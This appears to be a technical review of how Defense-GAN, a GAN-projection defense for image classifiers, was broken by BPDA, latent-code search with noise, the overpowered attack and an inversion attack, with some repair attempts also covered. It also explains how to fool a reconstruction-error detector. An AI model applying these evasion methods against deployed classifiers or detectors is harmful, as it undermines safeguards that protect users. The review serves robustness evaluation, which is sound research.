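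The trend matches the linear example, in which a shorter code leaves more of the gradient outside the range. The ratios are much smaller than random gradients would give, which is about 11 for a code of 8 numbers. If the linear model held exactly, the measured ratios would mean that 25%, 37% and 61% of the gradient's squared length lay along the range for the three generators, so the classifier's gradient largely follows directions in which digits vary.

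Chen and colleagues explain the trend a little differently. They say that BPDA assumes the adversarial image lies near the generator's range, and that a generator with a longer code comes closer to meeting this assumption. They add that BPDA may have worked as well as it did for Athalye and colleagues because the generator in that attack had a code of 128 numbers. Both explanations probably contribute, because a longer code brings the range closer to the image and also gives the range more directions.

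Some of the inversion attack's advantage may instead come from running it from two starting points, the clean image and an adversarial image among the generator's own outputs, and keeping the shorter perturbation. The BPDA baseline used the same objective and number of updates, but its description doesn't include a second start. The task also had only two classes, which left the attacker one wrong label to aim for, so these perturbation lengths don't carry over to the usual ten-digit test.

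Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Analysis by Synthesis, a defense that fits a separate generator to each class and picks the class whose generator reproduces the input best. The inversion attack needed average lengths of 4.85, 4.14 and 3.90 for the same three code sizes, against 6.16, 5.65 and 5.34 for the version of BPDA adapted to that defense. The inversion attack again had the advantage at every size, but its advantage did not shrink as the code grew, so the trend for Defense-GAN is not general.

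The third attack in the comparison, natural evolution strategies (NES), needs no derivative of the defense. It adds random noise εᵢ to the image, runs the complete defense on each noisy copy, and averages the noise vectors, weighted by the output F:

∇F(x′) ≈ (1/(nσ²)) Σᵢ εᵢ F(x′ + εᵢ)

Here n is the number of copies and σ² is the variance of the noise. Since F includes the real projection, the estimate has none of BPDA's bias, but it is very noisy. With 50 copies of a 1,024-pixel image, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.2, even if F is perfectly smooth. Most of each step is then random movement, which adds distortion just as the useless part of a BPDA step does.

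NES is also by far the most expensive of the three:

| Per update of the image | Inversion attack | BPDA | NES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Descent steps per projection | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| Descent steps in total | 150 | 300 | 15,000 |

Over 75 updates, this comes to about 11,000 descent steps for the inversion attack, 22,500 for BPDA and more than a million for NES. The inversion attack takes fewer steps than BPDA only because of the encoder's starting point, which would speed up BPDA just as well. The five backtracking steps provide the better gradient and add almost no computation.

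### Full gradients for later purifiers

Researchers attacking diffusion purifiers also started with approximations and eventually computed the full gradient. *ADBM* (2024) traces this history for DiffPure, a purifier with dozens of denoising steps. DiffPure's inventors estimated the gradient with the adjoint method, an approximation that saves memory, but later work found this attack flawed. A second team approximated the denoising process with a surrogate. A third computed the exact gradient by checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. *ADBM* found even that evaluation insufficient because it used too few attack steps or too few samples of the defense's randomness.

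In *Keep It Real*, the U-Net had given no signal, but an attack that used gradients through the entire purifier succeeded. It took two days on two A100 graphics cards. Checkpointing would also remove the memory problem in unrolling Defense-GAN's 200 steps, but the gradient could still vanish or explode along the way, a problem that backtracking avoids.

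## Are there adversarial images among the generator's own outputs?

Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among the generator's outputs for every MNIST digit they attacked. An ideal projection would pass these images to the classifier unchanged, but in practice Defense-GAN's search often altered them enough to restore the right label. Ilyas and colleagues later built an attack that works despite the search's errors, and it reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%.

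### Searching over latent codes

The attacks in the previous section changed pixels, so they needed to estimate how the reconstruction responds to each pixel. Reparameterization, another technique from "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security", needs no such estimate. The attacker considers only images that the generator can produce, x′ = G(z), and searches over the code z. Since an image in the range is its own nearest generated image, an ideal projection P satisfies

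P(G(z)) = G(z) for every z

The projection then leaves G(z) unchanged, so the defended classifier gives it the same label as the undefended one. The technique works against any defense with an optimization loop if the attacker can find a differentiable function whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, such as the generator in Defense-GAN.

To attack an image x, Athalye and colleagues minimized

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

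over z. The loss ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label, and c sets how much that matters compared with staying close to x. With J(z) as the generator's Jacobian, the gradient is

J(z)ᵀ [2(G(z) − x) + c∇ℓ(G(z))]

Defense-GAN follows this same gradient, without the c∇ℓ term, in its own search. The attacker adds that term to steer the search toward a wrong label. Each step takes one backward pass through the classifier and the generator, so the gradient doesn't pass through a long loop where it could vanish or explode. A generator that made this search hard for the attacker would probably make projection hard for the defender too.

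### The attack on an ideal projection

Athalye and colleagues trained a Wasserstein GAN on MNIST and a classifier with 99.3% accuracy on clean digits. They used gradient descent both to find the code of the generated image closest to x and to run the attack from that code. Each attack ran for 50,000 steps and took less than a minute. By comparison, one of their projections takes 400,000 steps, with 20 restarts of 20,000 steps each.

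| Target | Success rate | Mean normalized distortion | Mean ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | 100% | 0.0019 | 1.45 |
| Classifier behind an ideal projection | 100% | 0.0027 | about 2.1 |

The 100% success rate alone is weak evidence, because the attack had no distortion limit and the generator's range contains images of all ten digits. The amount of distortion is more informative. Restricting the attack to that range made the average perturbation only 46% longer, far less than the manifold hypothesis would suggest if adversarial images were rare there.

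Part of this extra length may come from the range error, the distance d from x to its closest generated image, rather than from fooling the classifier. Every generated image is at least that far from x. In the linear example, the line from x to its closest generated image is at right angles to any movement within the range, so moving a distance a from that image gives a total distance of √(d² + a²) from x. If a typical digit were 1.5 from the range, moving another 1.5 within it would account for the whole 2.1. A more accurate generator would reduce d, which could make this attack easier.

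### Why the real search blocked the attack

Athalye and colleagues found that the same attack did not succeed against the actual Defense-GAN. The search isn't given the attacker's code ẑ. It starts from random codes, stops after a fixed number of steps, and returns a somewhat different code, whose image the classifier may label correctly. The search always outputs a generated image, so it moves the attacker's image to another point in the generator's range, although Athalye and colleagues describe it as moving the image off the generator's manifold.

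A small movement can be enough to restore the correct label because the attack minimizes the distortion needed to cause a wrong one. Going further into the wrong class would only add distortion, so the search tends to end just past the decision boundary. From there, a random shift has roughly an even chance of crossing back.

The linear example shows roughly how large the shift could be. With 64 weak directions at s² = 0.01, a step size of 0.1 and L = 200, 67% of the difference between the random starting code and ẑ remains along each of them after the search. If both codes come from a standard Gaussian, the final code is about 7.6 away from ẑ, but the image is off by only about 0.76 because weak directions hardly affect the pixels. So the search can return an image that looks almost identical to the input from a code far from ẑ. After 20,000 steps, the error in these directions would be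 practically zero.

Defense-GAN's inaccuracy thus gave it some protection. This is a problem for Samangouei and colleagues' argument that a better generator and a better search bring the defense closer to its ideal, because an ideal search would have left these adversarial images intact. In their summary of results, Athalye and colleagues therefore list the defense's underlying principle as having 0% accuracy and attribute the real defense's higher accuracy to its imperfections. They attacked the real defense with BPDA, which reduced its accuracy to 55%.

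### The overpowered attack

Ilyas and colleagues had already found the same problem with INC. Their overpowered attack searches for two generated images that are close together but that the classifier treats differently. If a small perturbation changes INC's prediction, and the original and perturbed images are both close to their projections, then by the triangle inequality the two projections are such a pair.

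Let x be a clean image and x′ an attacked version at most ε away. Suppose INC accepts both, so each is at most η from its reconstruction. (Here η is INC's rejection threshold, not a step size.) If the two reconstructions are G(z) and G(z′), then

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

Any attack that changes INC's label therefore produces two generated images that are at most 2η + ε apart and have different labels. The overpowered attack looks for such a pair directly:

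maximize ‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖² over z and z′, with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + ε

C gives the classifier's output probabilities. The attack is "overpowered" because it can choose both images, while a real attacker has to start from a given x. If no pair within the limit had different labels, no perturbation of size ε could change INC's label on an image it accepts. Finding a pair doesn't prove that a real attacker could succeed, because the pair may be far from every real image. Failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist, since gradient descent can miss them.

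The bound depends on INC's rejection test. Defense-GAN accepts every image, so an attacked image may be further than η from its reconstruction. If the clean image is within η of the generator's range and the projection is ideal, this distance is at most η + ε, and the limit for the pair grows to 2η + 2ε. If the search is imperfect, there is no such limit.

We should also expect any useful classifier to give different labels to some pairs of nearly identical generated images. A generator is a continuous function, so if an attacker moves gradually from the code of a 3 to the code of a 7, the generated image changes gradually too. The label has to change at some point, and the images just before and just after that point can be arbitrarily close together. Even a perfect classifier has such pairs, because some generated shapes lie between two digits. The change in the output probabilities is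 therefore more informative than a change of label, since a classifier that is properly uncertain about borderline images would change its probabilities only slightly between the two.

Ilyas and colleagues ran the attack for 10,000 iterations on generated CelebA faces and a gender classifier. They set the limit 2η + ε to an ℓ2 length of about 1.57, which corresponds to an average squared difference of 0.0002 per color value. However, they counted pairs as close enough if the average squared difference was up to 0.0005, so some were up to 1.6 times as far apart as intended. Of the resulting pairs, 93% met this looser cutoff, and the classifier gave different labels to 57% of those. Many of the faces had features of both classes, and the two faces in a pair often differed in small but meaningful ways, such as facial hair or wider eyes, so some pairs may lie on either side of a reasonable boundary.

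When Ilyas and colleagues ran the pairs through the complete defense, both images in every pair received the same label, and they say Athalye's team confirmed this. They attributed the result to the projection, which did not return exactly the image it received. A table in the same paper still lists 0% accuracy for the INC-protected classifier under this attack, a figure that seems to be based on an ideal projection. They retrained the classifier against the overpowered attack rather than present the attack's failure as evidence of robustness.

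### An attack that allows for search errors

The overpowered attack cannot measure a defense's accuracy on a test set, because it chooses its own images. In a later version of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues adapted it to a fixed test image x. They also stopped assuming that the search would recover the attacker's code exactly:

maximize over z: the average over u of 𝓛(C(G(z + σu)), C(x))

subject to: ‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

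Here u is a random direction of length 1, so σu is noise of length σ. 𝓛 is the Carlini-Wagner loss, with its sign set so that it is high when the classifier gives the image generated from the noisy code a different label from x. The constraint applies to G(z), the image the attacker submits, which is generated without the noise. The limit is the largest distortion among BPDA's successful attacks, which corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 4.

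At each step, the attack averages the loss over random samples of the noise. This is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues used against defenses that make random choices. Suppose a defense applies a random transformation t to its input. A gradient for one choice of t may be useless for the next, so the attacker follows the gradient of the average loss instead:

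∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

The equation means that the attacker can draw several transformations, compute a gradient for each, and average the results. Against Defense-GAN, the exact equivalent would be to run the projection repeatedly and differentiate through each run. Ilyas and colleagues instead used random noise in the latent code to stand in for the search's errors, which takes less computation. While looking for an adversarial image, their attack needs to run the projection only to find a starting point. With 20 restarts of 20,000 steps each, averaging over even ten real projections would take four million descent steps for each update of z.

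To enforce the distance limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that sets the price of exceeding the limit and changes during the attack:

max over z, min over λ ≤ 0: average loss + λ(‖G(z) − x‖ / 784 − 0.0051)

If the image is too far from x, the expression in brackets is positive. Making λ more negative then lowers the total, and the update of z has to reduce the distance to raise it again. If the image is within the limit, the best value for λ is zero, and z can concentrate on fooling the classifier. This avoids having to choose the constant c in the earlier objective by hand. (The formula in the paper has the squared distance, without the division by 784, but the text states the limit as above.)

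The attack starts with z set to the code of the generated image closest to x, and λ set to −1000. It then alternates between updating z with Adam (learning rate 0.05) and updating λ with plain gradient descent (learning rate 10,000). λ and its learning rate are large in magnitude to compensate for the small numerical scale of the distances. At λ = −1000, exceeding the distance limit by 0.001 adds 1 to the loss.

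### Why the noise helps

Suppose the classifier mislabels the images of a small pocket of codes near x. An attack without noise may settle in the middle of the pocket, where the loss is high. If the search then returns a code slightly outside it, the classifier labels the image correctly. With noise, a pocket narrower than σ has a low average loss, because most of the noisy codes fall outside it. The attack does better in a larger region, where the classifier mislabels the image of whichever nearby code the search returns.

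Tolerating random errors need not require much distortion. Suppose the decision boundary is flat near the attacker's code and the code has 128 numbers, as Chen and colleagues report for the generator that Athalye's team used. A random shift of length σ typically moves the code toward or away from the boundary by only about σ/√128, or 0.09σ, because most of the shift runs parallel to the boundary. A code that is 0.18σ past the boundary would therefore still give the wrong label after about 98% of such shifts. For σ = 0.5, this margin is 0.09, while a Gaussian code with 128 numbers typically has a length of about 11. For σ = 3.5, the margin is still only about 0.6.

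Noise of equal size in all directions is a rough model of the search's real errors. In the linear example, those errors fall almost entirely in weak directions, so an attacker who relied on those directions would lose most of the effect. This approximation is good enough if the attack ends up in a region wide enough to include the codes that the search actually returns.

The later attack also has a different objective from reparameterization. Athalye's team looked for the smallest perturbation that worked, which puts the image close to the classifier's decision boundary. Ilyas and colleagues could use perturbations up to an ℓ2 length of 4, compared with the earlier average of 2.1, to make the wrong label more secure. Some of the improvement probably comes from this larger limit, so the result doesn't show how much the noise contributed.

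### The results on MNIST

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on all 10,000 MNIST test images, with two versions of the defense:

| Defense settings | Steps | Restarts | Noise length σ | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | 20,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Samangouei and colleagues | 200 | 10 | 1 to 3.5 | 5% |

With the longer search, 97% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 45% for BPDA under the same settings and distortion limit. This answered the challenge that Athalye and colleagues had posed in their conference slides. The earlier 55% accuracy was therefore due more to BPDA's weakness than to the defense's strength.

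The original settings were harder to attack in one respect, because with only 200 steps, reconstructions of the same image varied a lot from run to run and the attack needed more noise. Ilyas and colleagues tried six values of σ for each image: 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. A white-box attacker can try several values by running a copy of the defense and keeping an image that works.

But trying several times against a random defense can also make an attack look more reliable than it is. If each value of σ had an independent 40% chance of fooling the defense, six tries would succeed at least once on 95% of the images, the same rate as in the table. The tries are not independent, since an image that is easy to attack with one value is probably easy with the next, but the 5% is still weaker evidence than the 3%. A stricter test would submit each chosen image again with new random starting codes.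 Athalye and colleagues applied a similar test to two other randomized defenses, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the defense ten times out of ten.

Even with this reservation, inaccurate projection gave little lasting protection. It stopped an attack that depended on the search returning one exact code, but an attacker who expected errors could work around them. A defender could make the search even less accurate, but this also lowers accuracy on clean digits, as the results with few steps and restarts show.

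Searching the generator's range can also help attacks that then leave it. Chen and colleagues find one starting point for their inversion attack, the generated image G(u*), using almost the same objective as Athalye's team. The attack then changes the pixels freely. In the linear example, this can shorten the perturbation by removing the range error d, which an attacker confined to generated images can't avoid.

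### Would a reconstruction-error detector catch these images?

INC's rejection test and Samangouei and colleagues' detector both flag images that are far from their reconstructions. An adversarial image in the generator's range can be reconstructed perfectly, so these tests should tend not to flag it. The detection results described earlier don't test this inference, because they are for FGSM and CW images, which those attacks did not confine to the range.

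The inference does not need an exact search. On clean MNIST digits, the average error that Bora and colleagues measured corresponds to a squared distance of about 4. In the linear example with 200 steps, a generated image would have a squared distance of only about 0.6 from its reconstruction, even though the search ended far from the image's code. A threshold high enough to accept most real digits would also accept this image. The search could still get stuck in a bad local minimum and leave a large error, but restarts reduce that risk, and detection needs a good search anyway to avoid flagging clean images.

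Experiments with larger generators support the same conclusion. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, projected images onto several GANs by gradient descent with multiple restarts, much as Defense-GAN does. With StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet, the search reproduced generated images almost exactly, while the error on real training images was about ten times as large, so by this measure generated images look more normal than real photographs. The reconstructions of real birds were realistic but showed different birds.

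Distance from the range was also a poor sign that an image was unusual. A StyleGAN-XL trained only on photographs of blue herons reconstructed many sports cars about as accurately as herons, and it reconstructed single-color images better than either. When Friedman and Weiss used reconstruction error to pick out single-color images and pictures of house numbers, most of the GANs did worse than random guessing. They did not test adversarial images, and MNIST generators may behave differently. But their results undermine the assumption behind the detector, that natural images are close to the range and other images are far from it.

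A defender could also flag images with suspiciously small reconstruction errors. An attacker could respond by restoring the part of the clean image that the generator can't reproduce. If G(z*) is the reconstruction of the clean image x and G(ẑ) is the adversarial generated image, the attacker would submit

x′ = G(ẑ) + x − G(z*)

In the linear example, this image has the same reconstruction as G(ẑ) and the same reconstruction error as x, so neither an upper nor a lower threshold on the error could distinguish it from the clean image. It is also closer to x than G(ẑ) is. With a real generator, the reconstruction would change somewhat, and the attack might need adjusting.

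### Adversarial or ambiguous?

An image in the generator's range counts as an adversarial example only if a person would still give it the original label. If the generator produces an image halfway between a 3 and a 5, a classifier that labels it 5 is not clearly wrong.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) studied this problem using Squiggles, an artificial dataset whose images come from a known, differentiable process. That process also determines the correct label, so the experimenters could recompute the label after changing the latent coordinates instead of assuming that a small change preserved it. Attacks confined to these coordinates had limited success, and the images they produced looked ambiguous to people. Larger changes sometimes made an image easier to classify by turning it into a clear example of another class. On this dataset, images that were both natural and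 clearly mislabeled were hard to find.

This result supports the manifold hypothesis, but it doesn't show that Defense-GAN works. The Squiggles process produces the true set of images by definition, whereas a GAN only approximates the set of real digits and can produce shapes that no one would write. Chen and colleagues found that many of the reconstructions Defense-GAN gave the classifier during their inversion attack were ambiguous and did not belong to any class. They call the codes of such images holes in the latent space. To avoid them, they added a penalty to the projection for codes whose numbers didn't look like samples from a standard Gaussian, but the generator could still produce unnatural images from codes that satisfied this condition.

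An ambiguous reconstruction means different things in the two kinds of attack. In the inversion attack, the attacker submits an image outside the generator's range, which may still be a clear 3 to a person. If the projection turns it into something between a 3 and a 5, the defense has caused the error. In the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, the attacker submits a generated image, so a person would already see any ambiguity in it. The 97% success rate measures how often the classifier's label changed, and the distance limit alone does not guarantee that a person would still recognize every digit.

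## How large were the perturbations, and how much robustness was left?

The attack by Ilyas and colleagues reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST to 3%, using perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 4. This limit is almost three times the average length of 1.45 that fooled an undefended classifier. The result therefore shows that the defense fails against fairly large perturbations, but it doesn't measure how well the defense resists small ones.

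### Converting the distances to one scale

Athalye and colleagues report normalized distortions of 0.0019, 0.0027, and 0.0051. Multiplying these by 784 gives ordinary ℓ2 lengths of 1.5, 2.1, and 4.0.

The normalized figures make the perturbations look smaller than they are. Ilyas and colleagues describe the limit as 0.0051 "per pixel", which sounds like half a percent of the brightness range. That figure is an ℓ2 length of 4 divided by 784 pixels, but ℓ2 length grows with the square root of the number of changed pixels. A length of 4 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by 4/√784, or about 14% of the range.

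Distances in this unit also can't be compared across image sizes. The summary table by Athalye and colleagues lists an ℓ2 distance of 0.005 for both Defense-GAN and a defense tested on ImageNet. In the MNIST unit, 0.005 would allow a perturbation of length 447 on a 299 × 299-pixel photograph. An all-black photograph of that size is at a distance of only 518 from an all-white one, so the ImageNet entry must use a different definition.

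The distances from Chen and colleagues need halving because of their wider pixel scale. Their inversion attack then has an average length of 2.8 to 2.9, depending on the generator, and BPDA has one of 3.6 to 5.8. Two other differences remain:

- Their images had 32 × 32 pixels. If they enlarged the digits from 28 × 28, the same visible change covers more pixels and is 32/28 times as long, so 2.8 corresponds to about 2.4 on an original digit. If they only added a black border, no correction is necessary.
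- Their classifier distinguished only 3s from 5s. With nine wrong digits to choose from, an attacker would probably need shorter perturbations against a similar classifier.

The table gives the main MNIST results on the 0-to-1 scale, with the perturbation lengths from Chen and colleagues halved but not corrected for image size.

| Attack | Source | Projection | ℓ2 length | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
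| Attack on the undefended classifier | Athalye and colleagues | None | Average 1.45 | 0% |
| FGSM on a substitute network | Samangouei and colleagues | 200 steps, 10 restarts | Up to 8.4 | 88–92% |
| CW | Samangouei and colleagues | 200 steps, 10 restarts | No limit | 92–99% |
| Search over latent codes | Athalye and colleagues | Ideal | Average 2.1 | 0% |
| BPDA | Athalye and colleagues | 20,000 steps, 20 restarts | At most 4.0 when successful | 55% |
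| Search over latent codes with noise | Ilyas and colleagues | 20,000 steps, 20 restarts | Limit 4.0 | 3% |
| Search over latent codes with noise | Ilyas and colleagues | 200 steps, 10 restarts | Limit 4.0 | 5% |
| BPDA, 3s and 5s only | Chen and colleagues | 300 steps | Average 3.6 | – |
| Inversion attack, 3s and 5s only | Chen and colleagues | 150 steps | Average 2.8 | – |

The last two rows, for the 32-number code, list no accuracy because these attacks searched for the shortest perturbation that worked on each image. The average length of these perturbations can't be compared directly with a limit on length, because some digits need much less than the average of 2.8 and others much more.

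### Was 0.0051 a maximum or an average?

The two papers behind the main results describe the same distortion figure, 0.0051, differently. Athalye and colleagues give it as the maximum among their successful attacks. Ilyas and colleagues write in a footnote that it was the average in that earlier work, and that they used it as the maximum in their own. Athalye and colleagues were describing their own experiment, so their wording is more likely to be right.

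If 0.0051 was the maximum, every successful BPDA perturbation also satisfied the later limit, so the comparison between BPDA's 45% success rate and the later attack's 97% is nearly fair. It still somewhat favors the later attack, which could use the full length on every digit. BPDA penalized length instead of setting a fixed limit, which may have kept some perturbations well below 4.0 even where a longer one would have worked.

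If 0.0051 was an average, some BPDA perturbations were longer than 4.0, so the later attack did better under a stricter limit. Either way, the 3% accuracy applies to perturbations of length 4.0 or less.

### Is 4.0 small for a handwritten digit?

4.0 is large compared with the limits researchers usually set on MNIST. In the same paper, Ilyas and colleagues used limits of 1.5 and 2.5 when they tested adversarially trained classifiers.

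The larger limit was still a fair test of the original claims. Athalye and colleagues evaluated each defense under the conditions in which its inventors had claimed it was secure, and the Defense-GAN paper set no ℓ2 limit for the CW attack. Its FGSM tests with ε = 0.3 allowed perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4, and about 90% of the attacked digits were still classified correctly. The later attack reduced accuracy to 3% with perturbations less than half that length, so their direction mattered much more than their size.

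But a changed label is a mistake only if a person can still read the original digit. A perturbation of length 4.0 can turn 16 pixels from black to white. Sixteen white dots scattered over the image would hardly bother a reader, but the same pixels in a stroke two wide and eight long could close the lower loop of a 5 and make it a 6.

An early experiment suggests that people can read digits with much longer perturbations. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, a 2015 paper on an attack that changes selected pixels, reports that participants correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered MNIST digits and about 90% of digits in which the attack had altered less than 14.29% of the pixels. That threshold is 112 pixels, and changing all of them from black to white would give a perturbation of length 10.6.

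This doesn't settle the matter for Defense-GAN, because that attack was not designed to produce natural digit shapes. An attack that searches a generator's outputs changes digits in the ways real digits differ from one another, so a perturbation of the same length may be more likely to change which digit a person reads. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in a behavioral study that no pixel norm matches human perception, and neither do several alternatives, including structural similarity and distances between a network's internal features. So no single ℓ2 length can mark the point where people start to make mistakes.

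### Limits that apply to every classifier

The distances between digits of different classes also help show how large a perturbation of 4.0 is. Suppose a 3 and a 7 are at most 8.0 apart. The image halfway between them is then at most 4.0 from each, so an attacker could change either digit into it. A classifier can give this image only one label, which must be wrong for at least one of the original digits.

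*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) uses this argument to set an upper limit on the accuracy of any classifier under attack, including one behind a projection. It takes 2,000 training images each of the digits 3 and 7 and measures the distance from every 3 to every 7. For an attack limit β, it then pairs as many 3s as possible with 7s at most 2β away, using each image at most once. Any classifier must get at least one image in each pair wrong under attack. For example, 400 pairs would mean at least 400 errors on the 4,000 images, an error rate of at least 10%.

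In the same paper, convolutional networks trained on adversarial examples of 3s and 7s did worse than the theoretical limit, and training stopped converging once β exceeded 3.8. The paper's suggested explanation is that many of the attacked images were then close to the boundary between the classes. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do for MNIST, the perturbation limit used against Defense-GAN was slightly above 3.8. With all ten digits, some of which look more alike than a 3 and a 7, training might fail at a smaller β.

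*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends such limits to more than two classes and to the loss functions usually used to train networks. Extra classes can make the problem harder because an attacker may be able to turn a 4, a 7 and a 9 into the same image, so that any label is wrong for at least two of them. Leaving out the larger groups of classes simplifies the calculation and still gives a valid limit, though it may underestimate the errors.

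These results make it likely that some errors at 4.0 are unavoidable, but they don't explain an accuracy of 3%. Even if every 3 could be paired with a 7, a classifier that always answered "3" would get half of those images right. With ten balanced classes, a classifier that always gave the same answer would get 10% right under any attack, which is higher than Defense-GAN's accuracy.

### Does the defense fail at smaller lengths?

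Two other results suggest that it does. The search over latent codes needed perturbations with an average length of only 2.1 against an ideal projection, and the inversion attack needed 2.4 to 2.9 against the real one. But neither result gives the real Defense-GAN's accuracy on all ten digits at the usual limits of 1.5 and 2.5.

Running the strongest attack again with a limit of 1.5 would not give a reliable answer. That attack submits only generated images, and with the generator of Bora and colleagues, the nearest generated image was typically at a distance of about 2 from the original digit. If no generated image lies within 1.5, the attack fails whatever the classifier does, which makes the defense look robust. An attack at small limits has to be able to use images outside the generator's range, as the inversion attack can.

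### Fully circumvented, or as good as adversarial training?

Ilyas and colleagues say they fully circumvented Defense-GAN. A year later, Chen and colleagues presented a gradient-based attack stronger than BPDA, but concluded that Defense-GAN still protects about as well as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. They refer to an appendix for that comparison.

Both conclusions can be true because they depend on different measurements. Suppose a defense makes no mistakes on clean images, and the smallest perturbations that defeat it are spread evenly between 1.6 and 4.0 across digit images. The average is 2.8, about what the inversion attack needed. Accuracy depends on the perturbation limit, falling from 100% at 1.5 to about 63% at 2.5 and zero at 4.0.

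Adversarial training could also look much worse at 4.0 than at the usual limits. Ilyas and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD to attack two classifiers that had been adversarially trained for perturbations up to 1.5. TRADES is a version of adversarial training that balances robustness against accuracy on clean images.

| ℓ2 limit | Training by Mądry and colleagues | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.9% | 91.8% |
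| 2.5 | 75.9% | 68.9% |

They give no results for these classifiers at 4.0 to compare with the 3%. The available figures slightly favor adversarial training. Against PGD at 2.5, the classifier trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues still labeled three-quarters of the digits correctly, so PGD needed a larger perturbation for most of them. The inversion attack needed an average of 2.4 to 2.9 against Defense-GAN, even though its two-class task was harder for the attacker. But the classifiers and attacks were different, and PGD may have missed some adversarial examples, so the evidence is too weak to rank the two defenses firmly.

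Chen and colleagues also tested accuracy on only 100 images, so a measured accuracy of 50% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

A fair comparison would test both defenses on the same ten-digit test set and report accuracy on clean images and at several perturbation limits, such as 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0. It would also attack each defense with methods designed for it, and rerun Defense-GAN's projection with new random codes on every adversarial image. People should also look at the images, so that a digit that has really changed class isn't counted as a classifier's error.

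Measured robustness also depends on how attacks are combined. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the most successful attack for each image and then averaging over the images. If BPDA fooled a defense on half of the digits and a latent-code search fooled it on the other half, each attack alone would leave 50% accuracy, but together they would leave none. Combining attacks this way would be especially useful for Defense-GAN, because some attacks on it search the generator's range and others search outside it.

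### How recent work describes Defense-GAN

Some recent literature still presents the original results without the attacks. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that experiments show Defense-GAN's "consistent effectiveness" against different attacks, which closely follows the original paper's abstract. They don't cite any of the three papers that broke the defense. Their table of defenses lists BPDA among the attacks tested on two other methods, but only FGSM and CW for Defense-GAN.

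The same table gives Defense-GAN's best performance as 49.3% on CIFAR-10, although it lists only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as the datasets used. The survey doesn't explain the figure, and Samangouei and colleagues had not claimed that the defense was secure on CIFAR-10. The survey omits later attacks on MagNet as well as on Defense-GAN. It credits MagNet with 94% on MNIST, but Ilyas and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that Carlini and Wagner had broken it. These omissions matter because Chattopadhyay and colleagues intend the survey to help practitioners choose a defense.

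Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), instead describes Defense-GAN as broken and credits the break to *The Robust Manifold Defense*, the paper with the 3% result. This description is accurate for perturbations up to 4.0.

The 2025 test on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier used only standard attacks, so it doesn't show how much robustness remains on MNIST. No recent benchmark seems to repeat the adaptive attacks at several distortion limits. The best evidence still comes from the experiments of 2018 to 2020, which leave the original ten-digit defense's accuracy at distortion limits of 1.5 and 2.5 unknown.

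## Did better generators, better projection or retraining repair the defense?

Several teams improved parts of Defense-GAN, but few tested their versions against attacks designed for them. In those tests, no version matched the accuracy first reported on MNIST. The best figure, 96% accuracy on attacked digits, comes from a retrained classifier that seems to work without projection and was tested only with PGD.

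### Why some generated images fall between classes

Because a generator is continuous, a path of generated images connects every 3 to every 7. If real 3s and real 7s form separate groups with nothing between them, some images on that path don't look like any real digit.

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, proved that such images need not be rare among a generator's outputs. They model each class as its own surface, with some noise around it, and consider all images whose probability density is at least some threshold λ*. Their result has three conditions:

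- λ* is low enough that this set includes the surfaces of all the classes.
- Surfaces of different classes are more than 2δ* apart, where δ* is the distance beyond which the density of the noise is below λ*.
- The latent codes come from a mixture of n_Z Gaussian distributions, and n_Z is smaller than the number of separate pieces in the real data.

Under these conditions, the likely real images and the likely generated images form different numbers of pieces, however long or well the generator is trained. At least one image then has a density of λ* or more under the generator but less than λ* in the real data. Projection can return that image, and nothing ensures that the classifier will label it sensibly. An ordinary GAN draws its codes from a single Gaussian, so n_Z is 1. For ten well-separated digits, n_Z would need to be at least 10.

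Jang and colleagues focus on reversible generators, whose codes have as many numbers as the images have pixels. Defense-GAN's codes are much shorter, so its outputs have no density in the space of images and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The argument about paths still applies, because it depends only on continuity.

### Giving each class its own latent cluster

As a remedy, they propose drawing the codes from one Gaussian per class and training each Gaussian to produce its own class. They tested this with INC on three artificial datasets of points in a plane, where each class lies along a curve. They took 100 points from each curve and moved each point 0.2 perpendicular to the curve, in both directions. The table shows the average distance from the original point to the projection.

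| Data | One cluster too few | One cluster per class |
|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

With too few clusters, projection left the points at least three times as far from the originals as the perturbation had. The extra cluster reduced the error to between 23% and 29% of its earlier value. Part of this gain may come from better starting points, because the improved version starts a search on each curve, while the ordinary version can start on the wrong one and get stuck. In another test, Jang and colleagues gave both versions the same number of starts and applied them to deliberately overfitted classifiers. The version with a cluster per class again came closer to an ideal projection, though they judged this from plots of the decision boundaries.

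None of these tests included an attacker. The perturbations didn't depend on the classifier, and they pointed directly away from the curve, the direction in which projection removes perturbations best.

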